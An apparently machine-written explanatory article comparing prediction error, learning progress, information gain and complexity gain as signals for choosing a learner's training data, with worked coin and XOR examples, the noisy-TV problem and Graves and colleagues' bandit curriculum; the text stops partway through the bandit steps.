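# Learning progress, complexity or prediction error: which signal should select data for a learner?

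## What makes data interesting to a learner?

Someone or something has to decide which data a machine-learning system trains on next. The developers of a language model can collect far more text than they can train it on, and a robot's own movements determine what its camera records. A learner can waste most of its training on material it has already mastered or could never master. For some thirty-five years, researchers have looked for a number that the learner can compute from its own experience and use to avoid both.

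An agent that chooses its own actions can treat such a number as a reward. Researchers call this an *intrinsic reward* because it depends on the agent's own learning or surprise rather than on success at an outside task, such as finding food or winning a game. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of an environment full of boxes, where each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn and each blue box holds a white-noise generator. An agent with a sensible intrinsic reward should learn to open the next red box and leave the blue ones shut.

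The same kind of number can be used to choose which tasks a network trains on. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a probability distribution over training examples, a curriculum as a collection of tasks, and a *syllabus* as the changing distribution over those tasks from which the learner draws its next example. Graves and colleagues expected a good signal to favour "structure over noise", which is the same problem as the red and blue boxes.

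### The price of a wrong prediction

Most of the proposed signals start from *log loss*. A predictor gives a probability to each possible next outcome, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The loss is 1 bit if the predictor gave the actual outcome probability 1/2, 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave 0.1. A compression program that uses the predictor needs about that many bits to store the outcome. *Prediction error* is the broader term for how wrong the learner's current prediction is. Some systems measure it by log loss and others by squared error, the usual choice for continuous quantities.

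Some loss is unavoidable, even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. On a fair coin, such a forecaster's loss is 1 bit per toss, however many tosses they have seen. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) calculates that the lowest possible average loss is 0.881 bits per toss for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. This lowest average loss is the *entropy* of the source. When earlier symbols help to predict later ones, the relevant quantity is the entropy of the next symbol given the past.

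A learner with the wrong probabilities has an expected log loss higher than the entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact identity. Expected log loss equals the entropy of the outcome given the input, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's. The divergence is the extra loss, in bits, from a wrong forecast, and it is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. A learner that predicts 50/50 for the 70% coin has an expected loss of 1 bit, of which 0.881 is entropy and 0.119 is divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the entropy the *irreducible loss* and the divergence the *reducible loss*.

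The two parts are hard to measure separately because a learner observes only their sum. Henighan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on images, video and mathematics problems. The loss fell along a power law towards a constant, which they took as their estimate of the irreducible loss. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the trends with model size and computing budget gave almost the same constant, 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token (tokens are the pieces into which a model splits its data). For language they could get no meaningful estimate, even with the results for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Any signal that depends on the irreducible loss has the same problem.

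Uncertainty can be *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from the learner's ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would answer 50/50 in both cases, with an expected loss of 1 bit in each. They could remove only the uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

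Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data the learner can get, although the field often defines epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to that definition. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, the label always equals a hidden bit. One example from the second region reveals the bit, but a million more from the first reveal nothing about it. The learner's uncertainty about the bit is ignorance, yet more of the same data cannot reduce it. This matters for a learner that picks its own data, so the irreducible loss on a source is best understood as the loss that the given learner could not remove with any amount of further data from *that source*.

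### The candidate signals

The simplest proposal is to choose the data with the highest prediction error, but learning can't reduce all of that error. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an ideal Bayesian learner, the expected log loss on the next observation is the sum of two terms. One is the *information gain*, the amount by which the observation will shift the learner's beliefs about how its environment works, and the other is the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew this exactly. As the learner finds things out, information gain shrinks but the randomness remains, so an agent that maximises error can end up watching a *noisy TV*, the literature's term for an endless supply of unpredictable and unlearnable images.

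*Learning progress* is the rate at which the learner's loss on a source falls as it trains on that source. A source whose loss stays constant gives no reward, however high that loss is. Schmidhuber built agents on this principle in 1991.

Complexity is harder to define because the word has two senses in this literature. Graves and colleagues mean the complexity of the learner's model. Their *complexity gain* is the increase in the information held in the network's weights after a training step. It is based on the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the model and the data given the model. An extra bit in the weights is therefore justified only if it saves more than one bit in encoding the data, so the weights should gain information mainly from examples that allow the network to generalise.

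*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of data as the amount of structure it holds for an observer with a limited computing budget, a measure called epiplexity. This differs from the growth of a model, which stops when learning stops, because the structure remains in the dataset. Both senses differ from the classical one, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Under the classical definition, a long run of coin flips is almost always about as complex as a string of its length can be.

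### Four sources of bits

A very small learner is enough to show how these signals differ. It predicts a binary sequence one bit at a time, using only the two preceding bits. For each possible pair (00, 01, 10 and 11), it counts how often 0 and 1 came next. If a pair has been followed by n bits, k of them 1s, the learner gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) the next time that pair appears. Its predictions therefore start at 50/50 and move towards the observed frequencies. The learner can draw from four sources and keeps separate counts for each.

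- Source A produces nothing but ones.
- Source B is a fair coin.
- Source C takes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the previous two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and flips the result with probability 0.1.
- Source D is a strong pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output no efficient test can tell from coin flips without the secret seed.

| Source | Loss at the start | Average loss after about 40 bits | Floor for this learner | Final distance of the table from 50/50 |
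|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all ones | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| B: fair coin | 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 0 |
| C: noisy XOR | 1 | 0.52 | 0.469 | 2.1 |
| D: pseudorandom | 1 | 1.06 | about 1 | about 0 |

Losses and floors are in bits per symbol. The last column is the number of extra bits the 50/50 forecast would use compared with the learned one, summed over the pairs that occur.

The floor on the learner's loss for C is the entropy of a coin that lands one way nine times in ten, because the random flips remain after the learner has the XOR rule. D also has a floor for this learner, although anyone with the program and the seed could predict it perfectly. The learner's table of four tallies can't represent the program, so every entry stays near one half.

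At the start, the learner's loss is exactly 1 bit per symbol on all four sources, so prediction error cannot rank them. Nothing else the learner could compute in advance can rank them either, because its four tables are equally blank, so it has to draw some data before any signal can help. The tallying rule is the one a Bayesian would use after starting with the assumption that every bias of a coin is equally likely. For that Bayesian, the first bit of loss on each of the four sources consists of 0.28 bits of expected information gain and 0.72 bits of expected noise.

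Once it has done so, selecting data by prediction error gives a clear but bad result. The learner is sent to the coin and the pseudorandom generator, whose error per symbol will always be more than twice that of C.

Learning progress favours A first. The loss on A falls by 0.96 bits within the first forty symbols, against 0.48 for C, because A only ever uses one of the four tallies. Progress on A soon runs out, and C is then the best source of progress until its loss flattens out near 0.47. After that no source offers any progress, so the signal does not favour any of them. The coin also shows some apparent progress early on. After a single toss the learner gives a repeat a probability of two thirds, which raises its average loss to 1.085 bits, and only later do its estimates settle back towards one half. A learner that measured progress only during this recovery would record an improvement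 of up to a tenth of a bit on the coin. These figures are averages, and any single run is much noisier.

Ranking the sources by growth of the model reverses the order of A and C. On A, one table entry moves from 50/50 to near certainty, a growth of 1 bit. On C, four entries each move to roughly 90/10, adding 0.531 bits each, or about 2.12 bits in total. On the coin and the generator, the entries fluctuate without a lasting change. After training, both growth and progress stop on every source.

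Whether a complexity signal ignores noise depends on how we measure growth. A Bayesian learner also stores how sure it is of each entry in its table, so it learns something when it finds out that a coin is fair. If growth means the divergence of the learner's final beliefs from its initial ones, 1,000 bits from C add about 15 bits of information to the table, 1,000 coin flips add about 12, and 1,000 ones add only 8.5. By this measure, the coin ranks above the source of all ones. The gains shrink as the data accumulates, whereas prediction error on the coin does not, so the learner would not stay with the coin forever.

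Data complexity also favors C, which has the richest rule that this learner can use. It still favors C after ten million bits, long after the table has stopped changing. That is a serious fault in a signal meant to keep a learner learning, but not in one used once to choose a dataset for an untrained model.

### Structure for whom?

Suppose the learner can look at only one preceding bit. On source C, the bit before that one is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the visible bit is, so their XOR is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both of the learner's tallies settle at one half, so its floor rises from 0.469 to 1 bit per symbol even though the source has not changed, and it cannot tell C from a fair coin.

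Crutchfield and Feldman studied a close relative of C, a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. A third of its bits are determined by the two before them, yet the frequencies of single bits and adjacent pairs are the same as for coin flips. They conclude that, in general, an observer who misses a regularity will count it as randomness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly point out that adding a feature to a dataset can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, though the model then needs more data to fit. For source C, the added feature is the second preceding bit, and the model needs four tallies instead of two.

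The same effect appears in real text over much longer contexts. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on short stories and Wikipedia articles. The lowest achievable loss given the previous *n* tokens is a conditional entropy, which keeps falling as *n* grows. The amount of training data also matters, because correlations between distant tokens are weak and can't be distinguished from statistical noise in a small sample. A model can use them only after it has trained on enough text to detect them.

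Computing power also limits what a learner can get from data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can model and compute. Under this definition, processing data can create usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. Source D is the extreme case, since a rule determines it completely, but it looks random to any observer that has realistic computing power and lacks the seed.

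Whether data is interesting depends on which learner will train on it and on that learner's purpose. Graves and colleagues distinguish a network that must do well on every task in its curriculum from one that must do well only on the final task and uses the others to prepare for it. Schmidhuber's agent may have no outside task and need only improve its model of the world. Finzi and colleagues want data that gives a model structures it can reuse on problems nobody specified in advance. A signal that suits one of these learners may serve another badly, so the choice of signal depends on the learner's purpose.

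## Why was learning progress proposed in place of prediction error?

The argument for learning progress began with agents that had no task except to improve their own model of the world. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the first of them in 1990. It had two neural networks: a *world model*, which predicted the agent's next sensory input from its past inputs and actions, and a *controller*, which chose the actions. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restates the reward rule of that agent before replacing it. The controller received reinforcement whenever the world model's prediction and the actual observation disagreed. In the simplest version, the reinforcement was proportional to the error:

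reward = distance between the predicted next state and the actual next state

Schmidhuber expected this rule to keep moving the controller on to parts of the environment that the world model still predicted badly. The model trains on whatever the controller finds, so its error there falls, and the reward falls with it. The same reward therefore produces both what he called curiosity and what he called boredom. But this works only if a high error now means an improvement later, an assumption that Schmidhuber later called optimistic in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008).

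Raw prediction error is a good signal in some environments. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, argue that a curious agent should maximise the reducible part of its model's error. In a fully deterministic environment, a good enough model can remove all of the error, so raw error is the right reward. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, reviewed the early systems and concluded that choosing the largest error works efficiently when the relation to be learned is deterministic and the noise is the same everywhere. Uniform noise does little harm because it adds the same amount to every option's expected error, so their ranking doesn't change.

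Prediction error can even lead to skilled behaviour. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues used it to train agents in games and simulated robot tasks. One robot developed something like juggling, and two agents playing each other at the video game Pong learned to keep up rallies.

Rewarding prediction error causes trouble when some parts of the world are noisier than others. Schmidhuber wrote that in a non-deterministic environment, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reinforcement even though the model can't be expected to improve. This can happen even without true randomness. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the error stays high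 and the robot keeps crashing.

Schmidhuber had another objection to rewarding raw prediction error, unrelated to noise. He wanted a system to master the easy parts of an environment before the difficult but learnable ones, but this reward favours learning the difficult parts first.

### The television in the maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. In *The Playground Experiment* (2004), Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues imagined a robot staring for hours at a television that showed only "snow".

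Burda and colleagues pointed out that a better model would not solve the problem, because the agent would still be rewarded for the entropy of random transitions. They added the television to a simulated maze, along with an action that changed the channel. They then compared agents that predicted in two different sets of image features, with and without the TV. The TV drastically slowed learning, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to collect the maze's external reward consistently.

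One of those two sets of features was itself meant to avoid the problem. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed that an agent should predict only the features of its surroundings that it can influence. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes how the agent learns them. An encoder network turns each observation into a short list of features, and a second network uses the features from before and after a step to predict which action the agent took. Scenery that changes by itself, such as a flickering television, doesn't help predict the action, so the encoder doesn't learn to represent it.

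This fails when the agent can change the channel with a remote control. The change of image is then evidence of the agent's action, so training favors an encoder that represents it. Because the next image is still random, the prediction error stays high for as long as the agent keeps pressing the button.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how this weakness led to *random network distillation*, also from 2018. The agent feeds its current observation to a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output, instead of predicting what will happen next. The second network's error is the reward. The target depends only on the current observation, so random transitions between familiar images cause no lasting error. According to *BAMDP Shaping*, such an agent would not stay with a TV that flips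 among a few preset images, but a TV that shows an infinite set of new images could trap it forever. Both methods change what the agent predicts but still use prediction error as the reward.

### Rewarding the improvement

Schmidhuber's second reward of 1991 changed the rule so that the agent would learn which actions *improve* its world model and prefer those, however large or small the model's error is.

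To measure improvement, Schmidhuber added a confidence network, which learns to predict the size of the world model's error in a given situation. After each action, the world model trains on what happened, and the confidence network trains on the world model's latest error. The reward is the predicted error before this training minus the predicted error after it. The controller uses Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to, to maximise the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. On white noise, the predicted error settles at the noise level, and the reward averages zero from then on.

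He tested the system in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which reacted to the agent at random and some deterministically. The model's total squared error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The experiment showed that selective exploration helped, but it did not include an agent with the earlier reward for raw error. The claim that rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error under noise therefore still rested on the argument.

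The same paper suggests using the method to select training examples for any kind of learning system. This suggestion extended the idea from rewarding exploring agents to choosing data in general.

Bhaskara and Wang use the simplest form of the idea, in which the reward is the error on a transition before one training step minus the error on the same transition after it. This needs no confidence network, but it relies on a single noisy sample, so the reward can be positive even when the learner's predictions get worse. In the four-source example, training on the first toss of the fair coin cuts the tallying learner's loss on that toss from 1 bit to 0.585, which gives a reward of 0.415 bits, although its expected loss on the next toss has gone up.

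Oudeyer and colleagues similarly objected that comparing the learner just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance, and that it can't work for a learner that memorises each example at once. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) agrees that improvement is a better reward than current performance, but says the main difficulty for this family of methods is that sensory error is noisy.

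### Counting the bits saved

In his later work Schmidhuber restated improvement in prediction as improvement in compression. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it, and receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. Schmidhuber gives the formula in his 2010 overview. In its plainest form it is

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

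The history runs up to and including the latest observation, which only the new model has learned from. C, the total from the minimum description length principle, is the number of bits for the model plus the number of bits that correct its wrong predictions.

The agent must score the old and new models on the same history. If it scored each model on the data arriving at the time, a move from difficult to easy data would count as learning. C must also include the model's length, or the agent could earn a reward by memorising noise.

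A compressor that has not found the rule behind the noisy XOR source needs about 1,000 bits to store 1,000 bits of its output. One that has found the rule needs about 469 bits for the random flips, plus, say, 30 to state the rule. Finding the rule earns a one-time reward of about 500 bits. A model that memorised 1,000 coin flips would leave no errors to correct, but the model itself would take up about 1,000 bits, so the total would not shrink.

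Schmidhuber calls the compressibility of data to an observer its "subjective beauty", and defines its interest as the rate at which that compressibility grows. He points out that an agent rewarded for this growth should be as bored when it always stays in the dark as when it watches white noise, because it will not learn to compress either history any further. An agent can also earn this reward without acting, by finding a regularity in old records that it had missed.

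The formula requires a lot of computation, because scoring a model on the whole history takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber therefore suggests doing it only occasionally, in sleep-like phases. The agents he had built used only parts of the history. Delayed scoring also makes it harder to work out which past action led to the reward. The reward disappears once the model has learned a regularity, so a good reinforcement-learning algorithm has to predict the decline of its own reward. Standard algorithms are not guaranteed to do this well.

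### Comparing like with like

Most agents can't rescore their whole history, so they need a shortcut. An obvious one is to compare the average error over the last few moments with the average just before that, but this goes wrong when the agent has more than one activity to choose from.

Oudeyer and colleagues return to the robot in front of the snowy television. The robot sees an unpredictable image with its eyes open and a perfectly predictable black one with them closed, so its error drops sharply each time it closes them. The measure counts this drop as progress, although the robot has learned nothing. Error also drops when a robot switches from a difficult activity, such as gripping an object, to an easier one, and the robot can get more reward for switching than for actually improving at either activity. The rises and falls in error cancel over a full cycle of opening and closing its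 eyes, but a robot that chooses each action for its immediate reward does not add them up.

The remedy, *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, compares the current error with the error in similar past situations. When the robot closes its eyes, it compares its error with the error from the last time its eyes were closed. The error has not changed, so the robot gets no reward.

The robot has to discover for itself which situations are similar. The algorithm works as follows.

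1. It stores every experience: the sensor readings, the action, and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences begin in a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of them (50 in the 2004 version), the algorithm cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or action setting. It chooses the cut that leaves the least variance in the outcomes within each half, weighting the halves by size, so that experiences with similar consequences end up together.
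3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors. The robots in the experiments used a very simple predictor, which finds the most similar stored experience and predicts the same outcome.
4. The learning progress of a region is its average error at an earlier point minus its average error now. The 2007 version typically averaged over 25 errors and set the two points 15 visits apart.
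5. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region to which each belongs, and takes the one whose region has made the most progress recently. In a fixed share of cases it acts at random instead.

The clock in step 4 advances only when the robot visits the region, so the robot can leave an activity for a thousand steps and then resume the comparison where it stopped. Averaging over many errors also reduces the chance variation that makes a one-step measure unreliable.

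### A simulated room and a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot shared a room with a toy and had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. The pitch of the robot's sound controlled the toy. In one range of pitches, the toy moved at random, so no prediction was possible. In another, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. In the third, it stood still, and the distance depended on the speed of the wheels in a way that was more complicated but learnable. The robot started with no information about these ranges or the difference between a wheel and a loudspeaker.

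The robot tried everything equally for about 250 steps. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on those that made the toy stand still. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random.

The algorithm first split the robot's experiences by the pitch of the sound, which separated the easy range from the other two. Error fell sharply in the easy region but rose in the mixed one, so measured progress there was negative even though half of that region was learnable. Progress alone would not have led the robot to the part of its world where it had most to learn, but its random actions kept adding experiences to the mixed region until the algorithm split that too. Error then began to fall in the half where the toy stood still, while in the other half it kept rising until it levelled off.

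The team compared the algorithm with two others, one that always chose the largest expected error and one that acted at random. Every 100 actions they froze the learner and tested it on separate examples from the range where the toy stood still. The random robot did best at first, because a third of its experience came from that range while the curious robot was still exploring the easy sounds. After about 3,000 actions the curious robot moved to that range, spent 85% of its time there, and overtook the random robot. In a typical run, the curious robot's error levelled off at 0.09 after about 5,000 actions, while the random robot's levelled off at 0.096 after about 11,000. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned the relation about 2.6 times faster than the random one. The error-seeking robot spent its time in uninteresting situations and also learned more slowly.

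This experiment directly compared learning progress with prediction error, which the 1991 experiment did not, and learning progress clearly did better. The gain was mostly in speed, since the final errors were close. The test also covered only the range that the experimenters knew to be worth learning, and the easy sounds would have been somewhat useful to a learner interested in the whole room.

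The second experiment put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and five numbers set the details of each action. Three sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. People walking past could also set off the third sensor, which added some noise.

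In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot's behavior developed in an order that nobody had programmed. It began with random actions and then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, and then bashed in all directions, without aiming at anything. After that it looked back and forth around one of the toys. Finally it bit the toy that it could bite, and later bashed the one that it could bash.

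Each run took nearly a day, so the team trained a model of the mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran the algorithm 200 times in simulation. The robot reached a period of reliable biting in every run and a period of reliable bashing in 78% of them. The full sequence, in which looking came first and unaimed biting and bashing came before the aimed kind, appeared in 34% of runs. The play mat experiment adds evidence that a reward for progress can produce a sequence of increasingly difficult activities, though individual runs varied considerably. The evidence that this reward works better than a reward for error comes from the simulated room.

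### Information gain as the ideal

Learning can also be measured by how much a learner's beliefs change. Schmidhuber describes a 1995 system by Storck and colleagues whose reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities before and after each new observation. Baldi and Itti later used the same quantity to explain where people look and named it "Bayesian surprise".

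For a learner that weighs several hypotheses *h* about its world, the information gained from an observation *x* is

information gain = sum over all *h* of P(*h* | *x*) × log [P(*h* | *x*) / P(*h*)]

Suppose an agent can either roll a die that it knows to be fair or turn over a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Its expected log loss is 2.58 bits on every roll and 1 bit the first time it turns over the card. An agent that maximises expected loss will roll the die forever, even though it learns nothing from the rolls because it already knows the die is fair. An agent that maximises information gain will turn over the card, which gives it 1 bit of information, and then have nothing left to learn from either.

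Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter made the same distinction for idealised *knowledge-seeking agents* in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). These agents consider every computable environment that could have produced their experience, and their only goal is to find out which one they are in. In a deterministic environment, an agent can seek the observations it thought least likely, because every surprise rules out some hypotheses. In a random environment, the same agent would seek out noise. The agent in the 2013 paper instead maximises the expected divergence between its old and new beliefs, and the paper proves that it does not treat noise as information.

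Information gain is closely related to learning progress but is a different quantity. An ideal Bayesian learner's expected information gain is its own estimate of the reducible part of its loss. In a plot of loss against training, this corresponds to the height of the curve above its floor, while learning progress is the steepness of the curve. For many learners, both shrink together. But when the loss is far above its floor and not yet falling, the reducible loss is large while learning progress is zero.

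Information gain has two drawbacks as a practical reward. Computing it exactly means keeping a probability for every hypothesis, which is impossible for agents that consider all computable environments. It also depends on which hypotheses the learner can represent, as with the pseudorandom source. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program generates but a simple statistical learner will treat as noise.

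### When the error rises

Unlike information gain, which is never negative however the learner's beliefs change, learning progress can be negative. An agent that maximises learning progress will therefore avoid anything it is getting worse at.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that this is often the wrong response. The agent should explore the new version of a task if errors rise because the task has changed, and practise if they rise because it is forgetting. Suppose a robot's error on a toy fell to 0.1, and then training on something else raised it to 0.3. Signed progress is −0.2, which ranks the toy below a television showing static, whose progress is zero. The absolute value is 0.2, so the robot returns to the toy. Colas and colleagues had already used absolute changes this way in 2019 for an agent learning many goals at once.

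How much the objection matters depends on how the learner stores what it knows. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly because a single predictor trained on many activities tends to forget. Schmidhuber's compression formula deals with forgetting by scoring the new model on the entire history, so a training step that damages old predictions immediately reduces the reward. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the two 1991 rewards lack this protection because they score only the latest transition. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a single network that learns many tasks from a local measure of progress, and to any learner whose world changes.

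In the simulated room, absolute values would have rewarded the robot for the rising error in the mixed region, which would have drawn it to the part of its world that it found only through random actions. But they would also have rewarded it where the toy moved at random, because the error rose there for a while too.

Random variation in the measurements is a bigger problem. A learner that has completely mastered the noisy XOR source still has a loss of 0.15 bits on most symbols and 3.3 bits on the one in ten that the noise flips. If it compares its average loss over 25 symbols with the average over the next 25, the difference is zero on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.2 bits. That is two fifths of the drop from 1 bit to 0.469 that came from learning the rule, so a learner that measured progress by this absolute value would still rate the source highly when it had nothing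 left to learn from it.

One solution is to average the changes before taking the absolute value, so that the random ups and downs cancel. Schmidhuber included something like this in 1991 as an alternative to the confidence network. An extra network learned to predict how much each training step would change the world model's output, and the reward was the absolute value of that prediction. The extra network's low learning rate made its prediction an average over many steps. However, to reduce the false signal in the XOR example from 0.2 bits to 0.02, the learner would have to compare windows of 2,500 symbols instead of 25, and would take correspondingly longer to notice that it had started to forget.

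## How are learning progress and growth in complexity computed?

The last example compared losses on different data, which was noisy, so it needed windows of thousands of symbols. Graves and colleagues (2017) removed much of that noise by testing a network on the same data just before and just after a single training step. They also introduced the names that later work uses for these signals. Loss-driven signals measure the fall in loss, and complexity-driven signals measure the rise in the information held in the network's weights.

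### Measuring a fall in loss

Let θ be the network's weights before a training step on a sample x, θ′ the weights after it, and L(x, θ) the log loss on x with weights θ. The simplest signal is *prediction gain*, the fall in loss on x after that step, L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′). It has four variants.

| Signal | Formula | Data used to measure the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′) | the training sample itself |
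| Gradient prediction gain | ‖∇L(x, θ)‖² | the training sample itself |
| Self prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) | a fresh sample x′ from the same task |
| Target prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) | a fresh sample x′ from the final task |
| Mean prediction gain | L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) | a fresh sample x′ from a task chosen uniformly at random |

Prediction gain requires one extra run of the network, to find the loss on x after the step. Gradient prediction gain is the squared length of the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Training already computes the gradient, so this measure needs no extra run. A long gradient means that a small step should reduce the loss a lot, if the slope stays the same during the step.

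Target prediction gain seems the most relevant signal for a network that only has to do well on the final task, though it varies a lot from sample to sample. Graves and colleagues also point out that it conflicts with the purpose of a curriculum, because a curriculum is needed when the network can't yet improve on the difficult task and should start with something else. Mean prediction gain is for networks that must do well on every task. Choosing the test task at random adds further variation to this signal.

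Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) introduced the term prediction gain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Their game-playing agent had a model that gave every screen a probability, and prediction gain was the rise in a screen's log probability after the model was updated on it once more. They proved that prediction gain is at least as large as information gain for a Bayesian mixture of models, as long as updating on an observation never lowers the probability that any of the models gives it. The tallying learner in the four-source example is such a mixture, and its prediction gain of 0.415 bits on the first coin toss exceeds its information gain of 0.28 bits. Both shrink as evidence builds up, and after 1,000 evenly split tosses the prediction gain on the next one is about 0.0014 bits.

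Bellemare and colleagues thought this decline was too fast for exploration. Kolter and Ng had proved that a bonus can't guarantee near-optimal exploration if it shrinks as quickly as 1/N, where N is the number of visits. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used the model's probabilities before and after each screen to estimate N, and gave the agent a bonus that shrank as 1/√N.

When a network is trained by gradient descent with a fixed step size, each new example can move its weights about as far as the last one did, so its prediction gain on coin flips may not shrink.

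### Why prediction gain rewards noise

Graves and colleagues worked out how far prediction gain overstates progress by treating the loss as linear over one small training step.

1. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training sample. Gradient descent changes the weights by −αg, where α is the step size.
2. On any sample with gradient g′, the loss then falls by about α(g′ · g), the step size times the dot product of the two gradients.
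3. For a fresh sample from the same source, g′ and g are independent. The average fall is therefore α‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the source's average gradient. This is the true expected progress.
4. For the training sample itself, g′ is the same as g, so the average fall is α times the average of ‖g‖². That average equals ‖ḡ‖² plus the gradient variance, which is the mean squared distance of a single sample's gradient from ḡ.

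Subtracting the third result from the fourth gives the bias:

expected prediction gain = true expected progress + α × gradient variance

The last line of the published derivation leaves out α, although the lines before it require it.

A predictor with a single weight θ is enough to show the effect. It gives heads the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5. The gradient of its loss in nats is p − 1 after heads and p after tails, so at the start it is −0.5 or +0.5. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 90% of the time. The gains in the table are multiples of the step size α.

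| | Fair coin | 90/10 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0 | −0.4 |
| Gradient variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| True progress | 0 | 0.16 |
| Prediction gain, one toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction gain, batch of 32 tosses | 0.008 | 0.163 |

With single tosses, prediction gain doesn't distinguish the coins. Each step makes the outcome that just occurred more probable, and when the predictor gives heads and tails equal probability, the improvement is the same for either outcome. If the predictor averages its gradient over 32 tosses, the gradient's variance falls to one thirty-second. Almost all the apparent progress on the fair coin disappears, and the measured progress on the other coin comes close to the actual progress. Graves and colleagues drew each batch from a single task to reduce the noise in the signal.

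Batching reduces the bias but does not remove it. Suppose the predictor has a separate weight for each coin. As it learns the 90/10 coin, its true progress on that coin falls towards zero, while its measured gain on the fair coin stays at 0.008α. The fair coin scores higher once p, the predicted probability of heads on the 90/10 coin, reaches about 0.83. By then the predictor has removed about 94% of the reducible loss, so wrongly preferring the fair coin forgoes little learning. With single tosses, the fair coin scores higher as soon as p exceeds 0.5.

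Self prediction gain avoids this bias at any batch size because it tests the learner on a fresh sample. On the fair coin, it is +0.25α when the training and test tosses match and −0.25α when they differ, which averages to zero. Individual measurements are too noisy to be usable, so the learner also needs batches. Training on one batch of 32 tosses and testing on another reduces the typical fluctuation from 0.25α to about 0.008α.

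The straight-line approximation also becomes inaccurate for large steps. With a step size of 1, an update on one toss of the fair coin lowers the loss on that toss by 0.22 nats and raises the expected loss on the next toss by 0.03. Gradient prediction gain, which ignores the curvature of the loss, is 0.25.

### From a signal to a syllabus

A gain measures progress only on the task the learner has just tried, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing the next one. Graves and colleagues treated this choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only that machine's payoff. Each task is a machine, and the progress signal is the payoff. Each round has five steps.

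1. Draw a task from the current probabilities, and a batch from that task.
2. Train on the batch and compute the signal.
3. Divide the signal by the time needed to process the batch, since the aim is the fastest progress. In their experiments this time was simply the length of the longest input sequence.
4. Rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. Anything below the 20th percentile of past rewards becomes −1, anything above the 80th becomes 1, and values in between lie on a straight line.
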